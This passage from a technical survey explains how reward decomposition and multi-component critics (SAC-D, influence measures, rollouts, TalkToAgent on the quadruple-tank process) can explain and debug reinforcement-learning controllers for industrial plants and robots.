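The weights in the last part add up to 1, so that part is a weighted average of the plant's future potentials, which do depend on the move. Suppose one move takes the column to a steady state with potential −10 by the next minute, and another takes it to one with potential −30. The component values are then 20 − 10 = 10 and 20 − 30 = −10. The bars differ by 20, more than twice the quality advantage that decided the original comparison. A discount factor closer to 1 does not reduce this difference, because the contribution per minute shrinks but counts for proportionally longer.

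Two moves will rarely have such lasting effects, because the same policy takes over after either. If the potentials differ by 20 for only ten minutes, the shaping bar is about 1.9, still nearly half the margin of 4. The policy can also change, because the controller now has a reason to stay near the set point beyond the owner's objectives. The designers didn't choose this extra incentive, though it may be sensible for a plant.

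Even with the right formula, the critic has to learn that the shaping value is the same for every move. If its shaping head estimates 18 for raising steam and 23 for holding it, the composite values become 30 and 31, and the controller holds the steam because of an estimation error. Some error of this kind is unavoidable early in training, and it is how a potential-based term guides learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this term makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The term therefore acts as a first guess whose effect fades. In a critic with separate heads, the shaping head favours moves that raise the potential until it learns that all moves have the same shaping value.

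After training, engineers can replace the shaping term's head with the exact value, −Φ(*s*), because they wrote the potential themselves. They can also test the critic on a real plant, where the true values of energy and quality are unknown, by comparing this head's estimates with −Φ(*s*). A large gap is a warning that the critic may be inaccurate, but a small one does not prove that the other heads are accurate.

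### The shaping term in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander's code departs from the theorem in how it handles discounting and the end of a run. In *lunar_lander.py*, from the Gym library of simulated tasks, the potential falls by 100 for each unit of speed, tilt or distance from the pad, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. Each step's reward includes the new potential minus the old one, without discounting the new one. This would be correct for a controller that doesn't discount, but Juozapaitis and colleagues trained theirs with γ = 0.99. When the lander crashes, leaves the frame or comes to rest, the program replaces the whole reward for that step with −100 or +100, so nothing cancels the potential reached by then.

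This may be one reason why shaping dominated the explanations that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined near the landing pad. They used a slightly modified earlier version of the simulator, so this explanation holds only if that version calculated shaping in the same way. With a correct potential-based term, each of their four shaping bars would have been zero, because angle, leg contact, distance and speed each contribute a separate potential. Without the discount, the shaping bars can easily outweigh the other bars. For example, if not firing the main engine leaves the lander's speed 0.1 units higher for the next ten steps, its potential is lower by 10 at each of those steps. This produces a total shaping difference of about 1 point, compared with a fuel penalty of 0.3 points for firing the main engine for one step.

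The crash penalty may instead contribute little because the trained controller lands safely after either move, which would make the expected penalty almost the same for both, whatever the shaping term. Errors in the critic could also have produced some of the shaping bars. Retraining the lander with the discount restored and the final potential set to zero would help separate these causes.

### Shaping that changes the policy

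Some shaping terms, such as a penalty for abrupt valve moves, can't take the potential-based form because they depend on the move itself. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, show why a potential can't replace such a penalty. One of their potentials is the negative of a simulated machine's mechanical energy. If a motor alternates between full force in opposite directions, the energy changes in successive steps roughly cancel, so the potential does little to discourage the oscillation. A penalty on the size of each action, by contrast, applies at every step. Liao and colleagues add such a penalty knowing that it changes the best policy. Without it, performance fell by 17.2% for a simulated four-legged robot and by 20.7% for a one-legged one.

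Suppose that the engineers of the invented column charge for valve movement, and that this adds a component value of −5 to raising steam and nothing to holding it. If the other values stay as they were, raising steam is now worth 7 and holding it 8, so the controller holds. An operator who asks why the steam isn't rising gets this RDX for holding over raising:

| Reward component | Difference in favour of holding steam |
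|---|---:|
| Energy | +6 |
| Quality | −9 |
| Throughput | +2 |
| Penalty | −3 |
| Valve movement | +5 |
| **Margin** | **+1** |

The valve bar correctly explains the controller's choice, because without the penalty on valve movement the controller would have raised the steam. But no operator asked for smoother valve moves at the expense of off-specification product, and the engineers may have meant the penalty only to keep early training under control. They can lower it and retrain. If the movement does wear the valve out faster, the owner could put a price on the wear, which would make the penalty an ordinary business objective like energy.

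### Hiding, merging or labelling the shaping bars

Hiding a shaping bar is safe if the term is potential-based and the conditions hold, because the bar is then zero in the RDX. If the bar is hidden, a display of raw component values should also subtract the shaping value from the total so that the visible bars still add up to the total. Hiding the valve charge would be a mistake. The other four bars add up to −4 for holding steam, so the explanation would show raising steam as the better move even though the controller held it.

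Merging keeps the sum the same but can change what a bar means. If the designers fold the valve charge into energy, the energy advantage of holding steam grows from 6 to 11, and an operator would overestimate the saving in steam. A potential-based term does less harm. Folding it into quality would turn the raw quality values of −5 and −14 into 15 and 6. Charges for bad product can't be positive, but the difference between the two values is still 9. Engineers could give each objective its own potential without changing any bar in the RDX. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) covers shaping for rewards with several objectives.

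Labelling is the best choice for any shaping term that affects the policy. A display could put such terms in a separate group, marked as added for training, and still count them in the margin. The data can be easy to obtain if designers keep the terms separate from the start. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the landing task with a four-part reward, already lists shaping separately from the landing result and the two fuel penalties. Operators don't need the bars that are always zero, but the engineers who maintain the controller should see every shaping bar, because a nonzero value where zero is expected points to a fault.

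### Two systems from 2026 that keep shaping identifiable

In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train robots to pick up and place objects, using a critic with one head for completing the task and one for grasping. The grasp reward combines a potential-based term, calculated from the gripper's torque or width, with a penalty for switching the gripper between commands. They call the design a hybrid reward architecture (HRA), but they update both heads with actions from the robot's current policy, which avoids the main fault of the original HRA.

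The grasp head would need careful labelling in an explanation. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode, it contributes the same amount to the head's value for every move. A difference bar for "grasp" would then show only how much gripper switching each move is expected to cause, not how firmly the robot holds the object. Li and colleagues don't mention setting the final potential to zero, so some of the potential may remain in the bar.

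They compared their system with HIL-SERL, an earlier method for training robots with human corrections, in 20 trials per task. The success rate rose from 60% to 80% for a tennis ball, from 60% to 90% for a banana, from 0% to 55% for a metal pot, and from 25% to 95% for blocks in a simulation. The gains were large for the pot and the blocks, but the ball's was only four more successes in 20 trials. Their system also needed less human help, equivalent to 69 to 115 episodes per task, compared with 80 to 189 for HIL-SERL. Because the new system also trained the gripper differently and gave the arm and gripper a shared critic, the comparison doesn't show how much the split contributed.

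Liao and colleagues give a task potential, an energy potential and the action charge separate weights in the reward formula, but train a single critic on the sum. They measured returns, learning speed and variability for four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks. On the four-legged robot, the SAC algorithm's average return rose from 3,157 to 4,183, and the episodes it needed to reach a performance threshold fell from 1,240 to 890. The DDPG algorithm's return fell from 610 to 456, which they attribute partly to the action charge suppressing the large random moves that DDPG relies on to explore.

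An engineer could recover part of the split from such a critic without retraining it. If the theorem's conditions hold, each potential's component value is the negative of its weighted value in the current state, so it needs no separate head. The action charge, which is the term that can change the controller's choice, can't be calculated this way and would need its own head. Both teams aimed to improve learning and control, and neither lists explaining individual moves among its contributions.

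## Continuous control moves: soft actor-critic with one value per objective

Steam and reflux vary continuously, so a column's controller can't list every combination and pick the one with the highest composite value. Engineers often handle such problems by training an *actor-critic*, which pairs the critic with a second neural network, the actor. The actor proposes moves, and training adjusts it toward moves to which the critic assigns higher values.

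MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI split the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm of this kind, into one output per reward component and called the result SAC-D. SAC-D computes the weighted sum of these outputs before it adjusts the actor, so the actor is still trained on the whole reward. The same method works for other actor-critic algorithms that learn Q-values.

### One critic output for each component

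SAC-D updates its component values much as decomposed SARSA does, except that it draws the next move *a′* from the current actor. Every output uses the same *a′*, unlike in HRA. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already made this correction in a critic for a two-legged walking robot.

SAC also pays the actor to stay somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring. This entropy bonus is larger when the actor spreads its choices more widely. SAC-D treats it as one more component, with the reward

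$$r_{m+1}=-\gamma\,\alpha\log\pi(a'\,|\,s')$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. (MacGlashan and colleagues print this reward without the minus sign, but their formula for ordinary SAC includes it.)

Plant owners don't want random valve moves, so an operator's display should group the entropy bar with the shaping terms used only for training. The randomness also affects the other bars, because the critic learns to predict the reward that the randomized policy would collect. MacGlashan and colleagues tested their trained controllers with the actor's average move instead, as an engineer would probably run a plant. Decomposed SARSA has the same mild fault. Engineers could reduce it here by training the critic a little longer with the average move as *a′*.

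The recipe alone performed worse than SAC, and the team made two corrections. The first concerns a safeguard in SAC. An actor seeks out moves that its critic overrates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Applying this rule to each component separately makes the total too low, as an example with the invented column shows (without the entropy bonus):

| Estimate for raising steam | Energy | Quality | Throughput | Penalty | Total |
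|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First critic | −40 | −5 | 60 | −3 | 12 |
| Second critic | −43 | −3 | 58 | −1 | 11 |
| Lower figure for each component | −43 | −5 | 58 | −3 | 7 |

Neither critic's total is near 7. SAC-D instead takes all the component values from the critic with the lower total, which here is the second.

The other correction deals with conflicts between the outputs. They share most of their network, so an update that improves the energy estimate can make the quality estimate worse. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), developed for training one network on several tasks, chooses each update to maximize the improvement in the component that benefits least. In SAC-D, it tended to give less weight to components with large errors, which kept them from dominating training.

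### What the split costs in control performance

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions with SAC on eight simulated tasks: a continuous version of Lunar Lander and seven in which a simulated body walks, hops or runs. They used settings others had published for SAC, without tuning them for SAC-D. Averaged over the middle half of all runs, the naive version scored significantly lower than SAC. The version with both corrections scored slightly higher than SAC, though its results varied more. The extra resources SAC-D needs are mostly computing time. On the hardest walking task, SAC completed 174 training steps a second, SAC-D without CAGrad 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

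This is good evidence that splitting the critic need not make control worse, at least when the reward has few components. Seven of the eight tasks have only two to four components, and only Lunar Lander, with nine, comes close to an elaborate industrial reward.

The one clear failure was on Ant, a task with a four-legged body, where SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than every other version. Runs of Ant rarely end early, even with an untrained controller, so the critic trains on few examples of an early end. An early end cuts off all future rewards and penalties at once, and the critic's errors on these rare steps were large enough to destabilize learning. When the team removed early endings from the task, SAC-D and SAC performed about equally well.

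The single critic in SAC was probably less affected because costs and rewards partly cancel in the total. On the invented column, an emergency shutdown would take the composite value from 12 to 0, throughput from 60 to 0 and energy from −40 to 0. A critic that failed to predict the shutdown would be wrong by 12 in total and by 60 on throughput alone. Training penalizes squared error, so the loss on throughput would be 25 times a single critic's loss. Plants also shut down rarely, so engineers who split a plant's critic can expect this problem.

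### Influence: how far a component pulls the move

MacGlashan and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no second move for comparison. The *influence* of a component is how far the controller's move would shift if that component were missing. In its ideal form, it compares the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without component *i*:

$$\mathcal{I}_i^{*}(s)=\lVert\pi^{*}(s)-\pi^{*}_{\neg i}(s)\rVert$$

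Calculating this would mean training another controller for every component. The first approximation keeps the present policy's component values, leaves one out of the sum, and compares the move that maximizes the full sum with the one that maximizes the reduced sum. The second replaces the search for these two moves with a small step uphill from the actor's present move $\bar a$. The starting point cancels, which leaves

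$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{\bar a}Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\rVert=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i(s,\bar a)\rVert$$

where λ is the step size and the gradient ∇ measures how steeply a value changes with the move. The second equality holds because the full and reduced sums differ only by $w_iQ_i$. Dividing each component's influence by the total for all components gives its *fractional influence*.

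The team illustrates the idea with contour maps of three components over a two-dimensional move. Component 3 contributes a large value but has little influence because that value is nearly the same for every move. A potential-based shaping term is the extreme case, with a large raw value and no influence. Component 1 also has little influence, because component 2, which has high influence, outweighs it. Without component 2, the controller would move toward the peak of component 1.

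The final formula captures the flat component well but is less reliable when one component outweighs another. In a simpler column, only quality and energy count, and the controller sets the steam flow in tonnes per hour. The quality value is −9 times the squared distance from 8, and the energy value is minus the squared distance from 3, the lowest permitted flow. Their sum is highest at 7.5. At that flow, adding steam raises the quality value and lowers the energy value at the same rate of 9, so each has a fractional influence of 50%. But removing the quality objective would lower the flow by 4.5 tonnes per hour, while removing the energy objective would raise it by only 0.5.

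The two slopes must balance wherever the composite value peaks inside the permitted range, so no component can have more than half the total influence there. A larger share means the move is not at the critic's peak, perhaps because a valve has reached its limit. For a plant with only two or three valves, engineers could avoid the second approximation by searching a fine grid of settings for the best move with and without each component, which would give the shifts of 4.5 and 0.5 directly.

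MacGlashan and colleagues prefer influence to the RDX for continuous moves because it is easier to use and to average over many states. Engineers can use it to see which parts of the reward matter during training. During a run of the hardest walking task, forward progress mostly had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot nearly fell into a pit and later when it got stuck. On Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which the team took as a sign that the agent might rely too much on shaping.

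An operator usually needs to know whether an objective counts for or against the move. Influence has no sign, so it would not show that quality and energy favour opposite changes in steam. An RDX shows the direction and the controller's estimate of the gain or loss, but someone first has to choose an alternative move to compare.

### Choosing the move to compare with

On the simpler column, the controller's choice of 7.5 tonnes gives a different RDX for each alternative:

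| Alternative steam flow (tonnes per hour) | Quality | Energy | Margin for 7.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.4 | +0.99 | −0.89 | +0.10 |
| 7.0 | +6.75 | −4.25 | +2.50 |
| 8.0 | −2.25 | +4.75 | +2.50 |
| 3.0 | +222.75 | −20.25 | +202.50 |

The optimizer avoids using less steam because of quality and more steam because of energy, so the reason an operator sees depends on which alternative the display uses for comparison. The size of the difference between the alternative and the chosen move also matters. At 7.4, the margin is so small that an ordinary error in the critic could reverse it. At 3, the bars are huge, but the critic's training data probably included few moves like that in such a state, so its estimates may be unreliable.

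*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) describes a program that finds the alternative. It searches for the sequence of moves closest to the original that earns a higher total reward. It measures the distance between sequences by adding up the changes, each relative to the size of the original move. In one example, a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses over an hour earn a reward of 12.8, and the program finds a nearby sequence that earns 13.7 while obeying a rule for the dose at low glucose levels. A plant could use such rules to keep alternatives within its operating procedures.

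This method suits a review after a shift better than a live display, because it looks for what the controller should have done differently. It also has to train a separate policy to find the alternatives. An operator in the control room usually has an alternative in mind already, most often leaving the valve where it is. Holding the present setting is therefore a sensible default for comparison, as long as the operator can enter another value, such as a smaller rise in steam than the controller chose.

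Even then, the policy resumes control after one step, so "hold" means holding the steam constant for one minute. To find out what happens if the steam stays constant for the next hour, an operator needs a simulated run of the plant.

### Using the split to find faults

MacGlashan and colleagues built SAC-D mainly for developers, and they demonstrated it on three faults. In Lunar Lander, the critic's estimate of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator confirms a landing only after many steps, and the controller's observations don't change during that delay, so the critic had no input showing how much time had passed.

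The team added an observation that measures how long the lander has been still, then trained two new value estimators on 2,000 recorded runs, one with the addition and one without. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the addition reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual return from 0.521 to 0.996. A plant's controller may be missing similar information if it has no input for the age of the latest laboratory result. Comparing each component's estimate with the reward the plant later collected for that component could reveal the problem, which a comparison of totals might hide.

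The second fault was an impossible sign, of the kind Juozapaitis and colleagues had used to detect errors. After the controller had learned to land, its estimates for the crash penalty drifted above and below zero. MacGlashan and colleagues prevented this by capping the learning target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\bigl(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\bigr)$$

They also penalized the critic directly for positive estimates. The controller did not land any better, but its estimates became easier to interpret. An engineer should still log how often the cap applies, because an impossible value is a sign that the critic is wrong, and the cap hides it.

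The third fault slowed learning on the hardest walking task. An untrained controller falls often and rarely walks, so it learned about the penalty for falling first and tended to stand still. Early in training, the penalty's influence was high, while the estimated value of forward progress stayed near zero. The team started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. Over ten trials, this significantly increased forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps, although the controller eventually learned the task without this change. For a plant, engineers should try this only in a simulator, since a very low penalty does little to keep the controller within the limit.

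### Split critics in robotics since 2025

The recent method most similar to SAC-D is *SLAC* (2025), which uses SAC with a separate Q-value for each reward term. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín used it to train a real two-armed mobile robot to wipe a whiteboard and clear a table. After 50 minutes of practice on each of four tasks, the robot succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 attempts, while the best competing method succeeded in at most 4. Much of this gain may come from other parts of the system, such as movements the robot had already learned in a simulator. But in a separate test of the simulator stage, splitting the critic clearly helped.

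Hu and colleagues also leave out of each critic's input the parts of a move that don't affect that critic's reward term. They identify these parts with a statistical test on random practice data. In an explanation, this would remove spurious bars, such as a change in energy cost from a valve that has no effect on energy. But the test measures only the reward collected during one action, so it could hide a real effect in a column, where a change in reflux may alter the energy cost much later.

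Many other robot controllers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose critic usually estimates the value of a state rather than a move. Splitting such a critic shows how much of each component the controller expects from that state on, but not how two possible moves differ. To produce an RDX, an engineer would also need a model that predicts where each move leads. MacGlashan and colleagues say that their approach works best with algorithms that learn Q-values.

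Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, tested a split PPO critic on 13 standard robot tasks and on two with extra objectives. As with SAC-D, separate outputs alone did not reliably improve control. Performance rose 2.1% on the standard tasks but fell 12% on the other two, with each change measured as a percentage of the average of the two scores being compared. Adding a method for resolving conflicts between the objectives' gradients produced gains of 4.6% and 41.2%, respectively.

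The two remedies affect explanations differently. CAGrad changes only how SAC-D's critic learns, and the actor is still trained to maximize the weighted sum. Munn and colleagues instead change the actor's updates, removing the part of a secondary term, such as a penalty on motor torque, that conflicts with the main task. The actor then no longer simply maximizes the sum, so even perfectly accurate bars could have a higher total for a move it rejected than for the one it chose.

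Rescaling can cause a similar mismatch. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) normalizes each critic's estimate of how much better a move is than usual before adding the estimates. The balance between objectives then depends partly on recent data, so the weights in the reward formula no longer fully describe it. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) instead combines the estimates using explicit weights, which a display could reuse.

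Claims that separate critics improve control also need care. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared a humanoid robot that had separate critics for walking and reaching with one that had a single critic. The robot with separate critics got to its targets 3.5 times as fast when the test locked the single-critic robot's fingers, which that robot had learned to move in training, but only 1.3 times as fast when those fingers were free. The two training runs also differed in several other ways, so Yardımcı does not attribute even the smaller gap to the critics.

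For a plant, an accurate critic matters more than the speed a robot needs. MacGlashan and colleagues studied only rewards that are weighted sums, and they describe component values as an agent's beliefs. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) shows how unreliable such beliefs can be in a process-control task built from a real water treatment system's data. Controllers that learned only from the critic's estimates varied greatly between training runs, probably because the estimates were wrong. Mixing in observed rewards made the controllers more stable and improved their performance. But the critic's values alone then no longer determine what the actor learns, which weakens the link between the bars and the move.

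## A process-control test: the quadruple tank

An engineer who has a simulator of the plant can split the reward even when the controller's critic has only one output. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a standard process-control problem in which two pumps must hold the water in two tanks at the right levels. Users can also ask the system questions about the controller in ordinary language. A large language model picks an explanation method and turns the result into a short written answer.

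### Four tanks and two pumps

Engineers at the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden built the process in 1996, and Johansson, Horch and colleagues (1999), in *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process*, describe how it works. Two tanks stand side by side, with an upper tank above each that drains into it. Pump 1 sends part of its water straight to lower tank 1 and the rest to the upper tank above tank 2. Pump 2 sends part of its water straight to lower tank 2 and the rest to the upper tank above tank 1. Each pump therefore affects both of the levels that the controller has to hold. For tank 1, the balance of water is

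$$A_1\frac{dh_1}{dt}=f_1k_1v_1+a_3\sqrt{2gh_3}-a_1\sqrt{2gh_1}$$

where $h_1$ is its level, $h_3$ the level in the tank above it, $A_1$ its cross-section, $a_1$ and $a_3$ the sizes of the two outlet holes, and *g* the acceleration of gravity. Pump 1 runs at voltage $v_1$ and delivers $k_1v_1$ of water, of which a valve sends the fraction $f_1$ directly to tank 1.

If the two valve fractions add up to more than 1, most of the water goes directly to the lower tanks, and a separate control loop for each pump works well. If they add up to less than 1, most of the water goes through the upper tanks first. It is then better to control tank 2 with pump 1 and tank 1 with pump 2. A level can also first move the wrong way, which engineers call an inverse response.

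Suppose each valve sends 40% of the water directly to the lower tank. To increase the flow into tank 1 by a litre a minute with no change for tank 2, the controller has to raise pump 2 by 3 litres a minute and lower pump 1 by 2. Tank 1 loses 0.8 litres a minute of direct flow at once, but the extra 1.8 litres a minute arrive only as the tank above it fills, so the level in tank 1 falls before it rises.

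The process also responds much more slowly in this setting. Johansson and colleagues found that some students thought something was wrong with their design and stopped the experiment to look for the problem. An operator who sees a level fall just after asking for it to rise could easily do the same.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

Kim and colleagues trained their controller with soft actor-critic on a simulated version of the tanks from *PC-Gym*. At each step *t*, the reward is

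$$r_t=-\left[100\,(\hat x_{1,t}-\hat s_{1,t})^2+100\,(\hat x_{2,t}-\hat s_{2,t})^2+\lVert\hat u_t-\hat u_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the levels in the two lower tanks, $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$ their set points, and $\hat u$ the settings of both pumps, all on normalized scales. The reward is a plain sum of three components, so the component values add up. A level error of 0.1 costs 1 point in every step that it lasts. Changing one pump's setting by 1 also costs 1 point, but only once.

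A step lasts 20 seconds and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward 200 seconds ahead is ten steps away, so it counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its undiscounted value. The set points change every 800 seconds, and a reward that far ahead counts for only 1.5%. A reward an hour ahead counts for almost nothing. For it to count for about a third, the discount factor would have to be 0.994.

This matters for inverse responses. Suppose a move makes the reward 1 point worse in each step while a level goes the wrong way, and 1 point better in each step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the move is worthwhile only if the bad phase lasts no more than six steps, which is two minutes. With 0.99, the bad phase could last about 23 minutes. A controller can thus reject a sensible move because its horizon is too short. The RDX would not reveal this, because its component values use the same discount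 factor and would show the loss as larger than the gain.

### Rewriting the reward and running the simulator

TalkToAgent gives a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1, five roles. A coordinator chooses a tool for the user's question, and a coder writes any program the tool needs. An evaluator checks the program, a debugger suggests corrections, and an explainer describes the resulting charts.

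To answer a question about what the controller is trying to achieve, the coder receives the program that calculates the reward and rewrites it to return each component separately, with a name. The simulator then starts from the state in question, makes the controller's move and lets the policy choose the later moves. It records each component's reward at every step.

Kim and colleagues thus split the forecast like a table, with a row for each component and a column for each step. Discounting the entries in a row and adding them up gives that component's value. The entries also show when the rewards and penalties arrive.

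The explanation depends on the rewritten reward program. Kim and colleagues say the evaluator also checks reward programs, but the instructions they publish for it mention only alternative control policies. They don't report testing whether the parts add up to the original reward. An engineer can test this without a language model by running both programs on the same recorded steps and comparing the totals. This would expose a missing term, a wrong sign or a lost factor of 100.

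Adding up the parts would not reveal swapped labels, because the total stays the same even if the error for tank 2 is labeled as tank 1. The engineer can catch a swap by changing one level at a time and seeing which part responds. Splitting a three-term reward by hand is probably quicker than using a language model. A model would save more work on the long reward programs of a real plant, where checking is also more important.

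### A forecast from the simulator or from the critic

A rollout and a decomposed critic both produce component values. The rollout gets them by simulating the plant under the policy, while the critic provides the estimates that the controller learned during training and that shaped the policy.

For the Cliffworld agent that kept bumping into a wall, a rollout would have correctly predicted no gold, and an operator could have seen that the agent was stuck. But the rollout would not have shown that the cause was the false expectation in the learned values.

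The two can also disagree about an ordinary move. On the invented distillation column, the critic put the quality value of holding steam at −14, which made raising steam better by 4. Suppose a rollout puts it at −7 and agrees with the critic on everything else:

| Reward component | Difference from the critic | Difference from the rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Energy | −6 | −6 |
| Quality | +9 | +2 |
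| Throughput | −2 | −2 |
| Penalty | +3 | +3 |
| **Margin for raising steam** | **+4** | **−3** |

According to the simulator, the controller made the wrong move. If the controller trained in this simulator, the error is more likely to be in the critic. If it kept learning on the real column, the critic may have learned the effect of something missing from the simulator, such as dirt in the reboiler. An operator can't tell from the bars which is wrong, but the disagreement is a good reason to call an engineer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a controller trained in a faulty simulator can have the same faults.

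Kim and colleagues chose rollouts because rollouts work with a controller that is already trained, although they acknowledge that a real application may not have a simulator. Rollouts have another advantage on the tanks. The controller observes four levels and two level errors, but not the previous pump settings, which are needed to calculate the first penalty for pump changes. The simulator can calculate this penalty, whereas a critic with the same inputs as the controller could only estimate it. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar gap in Lunar Lander, where a time signal was missing.

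A simulator can also use information that the controller did not have. If it replays the recorded set points, a rollout that starts 200 seconds before a set-point change includes the penalty from that change, although the controller could not have predicted it. The critic would instead have learned an average over the changes that occurred in training.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object to relying on the single most likely rollout, because it can miss much of what might happen in a random process. For a column with a varying feed, engineers would need to average many rollouts. They should use the same feed disturbances for both moves, so that less of the difference is due to chance. Ruggeri and colleagues also point out that small errors build up from step to step if the simulator has to be learned from data.

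### When the gains and losses arrive

An inverse response shows why the timing matters. Here are invented, already discounted differences between changing the pumps and leaving them alone, when tank 1 has to rise:

| Reward component | First minute | Next three minutes | Later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tank 1 level | −3 | +5 | +2 | +4 |
| Tank 2 level | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pump change | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
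| **All components** | **−5** | **+5** | **+2** | **+2** |

The last column, the RDX, attributes the move to tank 1, which is hard to believe while that tank's level is falling. The first column shows that the fall is part of the plan, and the second shows when to expect the recovery. If the level is still falling after four minutes, something is wrong.

Ruggeri and colleagues obtain the timing without a simulator. Their method learns a separate value for each horizon, where $Q_h$ is the expected discounted total of the first *h* rewards. The update is

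$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')\right]$$

with *a′* drawn from the policy that needs explaining. The expected reward exactly *h* steps ahead is then $(Q_{h+1}-Q_h)/\gamma^{h}$. The same calculation works for each reward component, and for the probability of an event, such as a shutdown. It also covers moves that the policy would reject, as long as the training data include them.

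They tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a drop-off after about 9 or 10 steps. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and dropping the passenger off after 23 to 29 steps. A single Q-value would not have shown this change of plan.

Because the task is small, the team could compare the learned probabilities with exact ones. The mean squared errors were below 0.0006, or a typical error of at most 2 or 3 percentage points. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. However, the largest errors averaged 0.28 for the moves the policy chose and 0.78 for those it rejected. An operator asks about one move at one moment, often a rejected move, so a low average error gives little assurance that the explanation for that move is accurate.

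In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) give the network one output for each of the next *N* rewards and one for all later rewards. They train each output on the preceding output's estimate for the next state, since a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move. Training only the sum of the outputs did not produce the right split. A split by component has the same weakness, because errors can cancel in the total.

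Towers and colleagues retrained existing controllers for three Atari games. The new versions roughly matched the old ones' scores but computed about 10% fewer steps per second, partly because of the retraining method. In a fourth game, Seaquest, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The two forecasts differed by one early gain and one later loss of similar size, which suggests that waiting would only have delayed the same reward. An RDX would show a small advantage for firing, but it wouldn't show that the agent would fire a moment later anyway.

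Their method can group steps to reach further ahead. With 20-second steps, 40 outputs that each cover three minutes would span two hours. They leave combining this method with reward components to future work. A plant with four components would need more than 160 outputs, and the critic would have to get all of them right. Rollouts produce the same table without any extra learning.

### What Kim and colleagues measured

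One test asked whether the coordinator picks the right tool. Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions about which observation mattered most, what the controller expected, and what would have happened under other moves, behaviours or policies. They ran the test ten times, with and without a few worked examples in the instructions:

| Model | Correct with examples | Correct without examples |
|---|---:|---:|
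| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have answered. GPT-4.1 extracted every number and time correctly. Newer models would probably do at least as well, but operators' questions during a disturbance may be much less tidy than those a research team writes.

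The other test concerned programs for alternative policies, such as a controller that switches each pump between two voltages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each had up to ten attempts at ten requests for such programs, and the team repeated the experiment seven times. An attempt succeeded if the program ran and the evaluator, itself a language model, accepted the result. The debugger clearly reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often got stuck on one kind of programming error.

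Neither test measured the accuracy of the reward split, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with only one example. They asked what the controller was trying to achieve 4,000 seconds into a run, when the set points had just changed. The chart showed a large initial penalty for tank 2's level that shrank quickly, and both levels later approached their set points. TalkToAgent answered that the controller prioritized tank 2 and then returned to balanced control.

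The order of events is plausible, since the level in tank 1 showed an inverse response at about that time. But the chart can't show that the controller favoured tank 2. Both levels have the same weight, so a tall penalty bar for tank 2 means only that its level was far from the set point, which would have been true after almost any move. To show a preference, the team would have needed to compare the chosen move with another one, component by component.

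TalkToAgent can simulate the alternatives that such a comparison needs, and can keep them up for longer than one step. In one example it held both pumps at fixed voltages for 200 seconds before returning control to the policy. For a "conservative" alternative, the system smooths the moves that the controller originally made:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

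With α = 0.3, each new setting moves 30% of the way to the original one. This conveniently translates a vague word into numbers, but the smoothed moves still respond to the levels of the original run. A cautious controller that responded to the actual levels would probably do better, so the comparison may favor the trained one.

The written answers also need checking. In another example, Kim and colleagues reversed the pump moves for 200 seconds to see whether this would prevent the inverse response in tank 1. According to their main text, the inverse response in tank 1 eased at once but the one in tank 2 grew. But according to the full answer in their supplement, the reversal amplified the inverse response and destabilized both levels. Control got worse overall in both accounts, but they contradict each other on tank 1. Kim and colleagues note that the wording can vary between runs while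 the charts stay the same, so a control room should at least show the chart next to the text.

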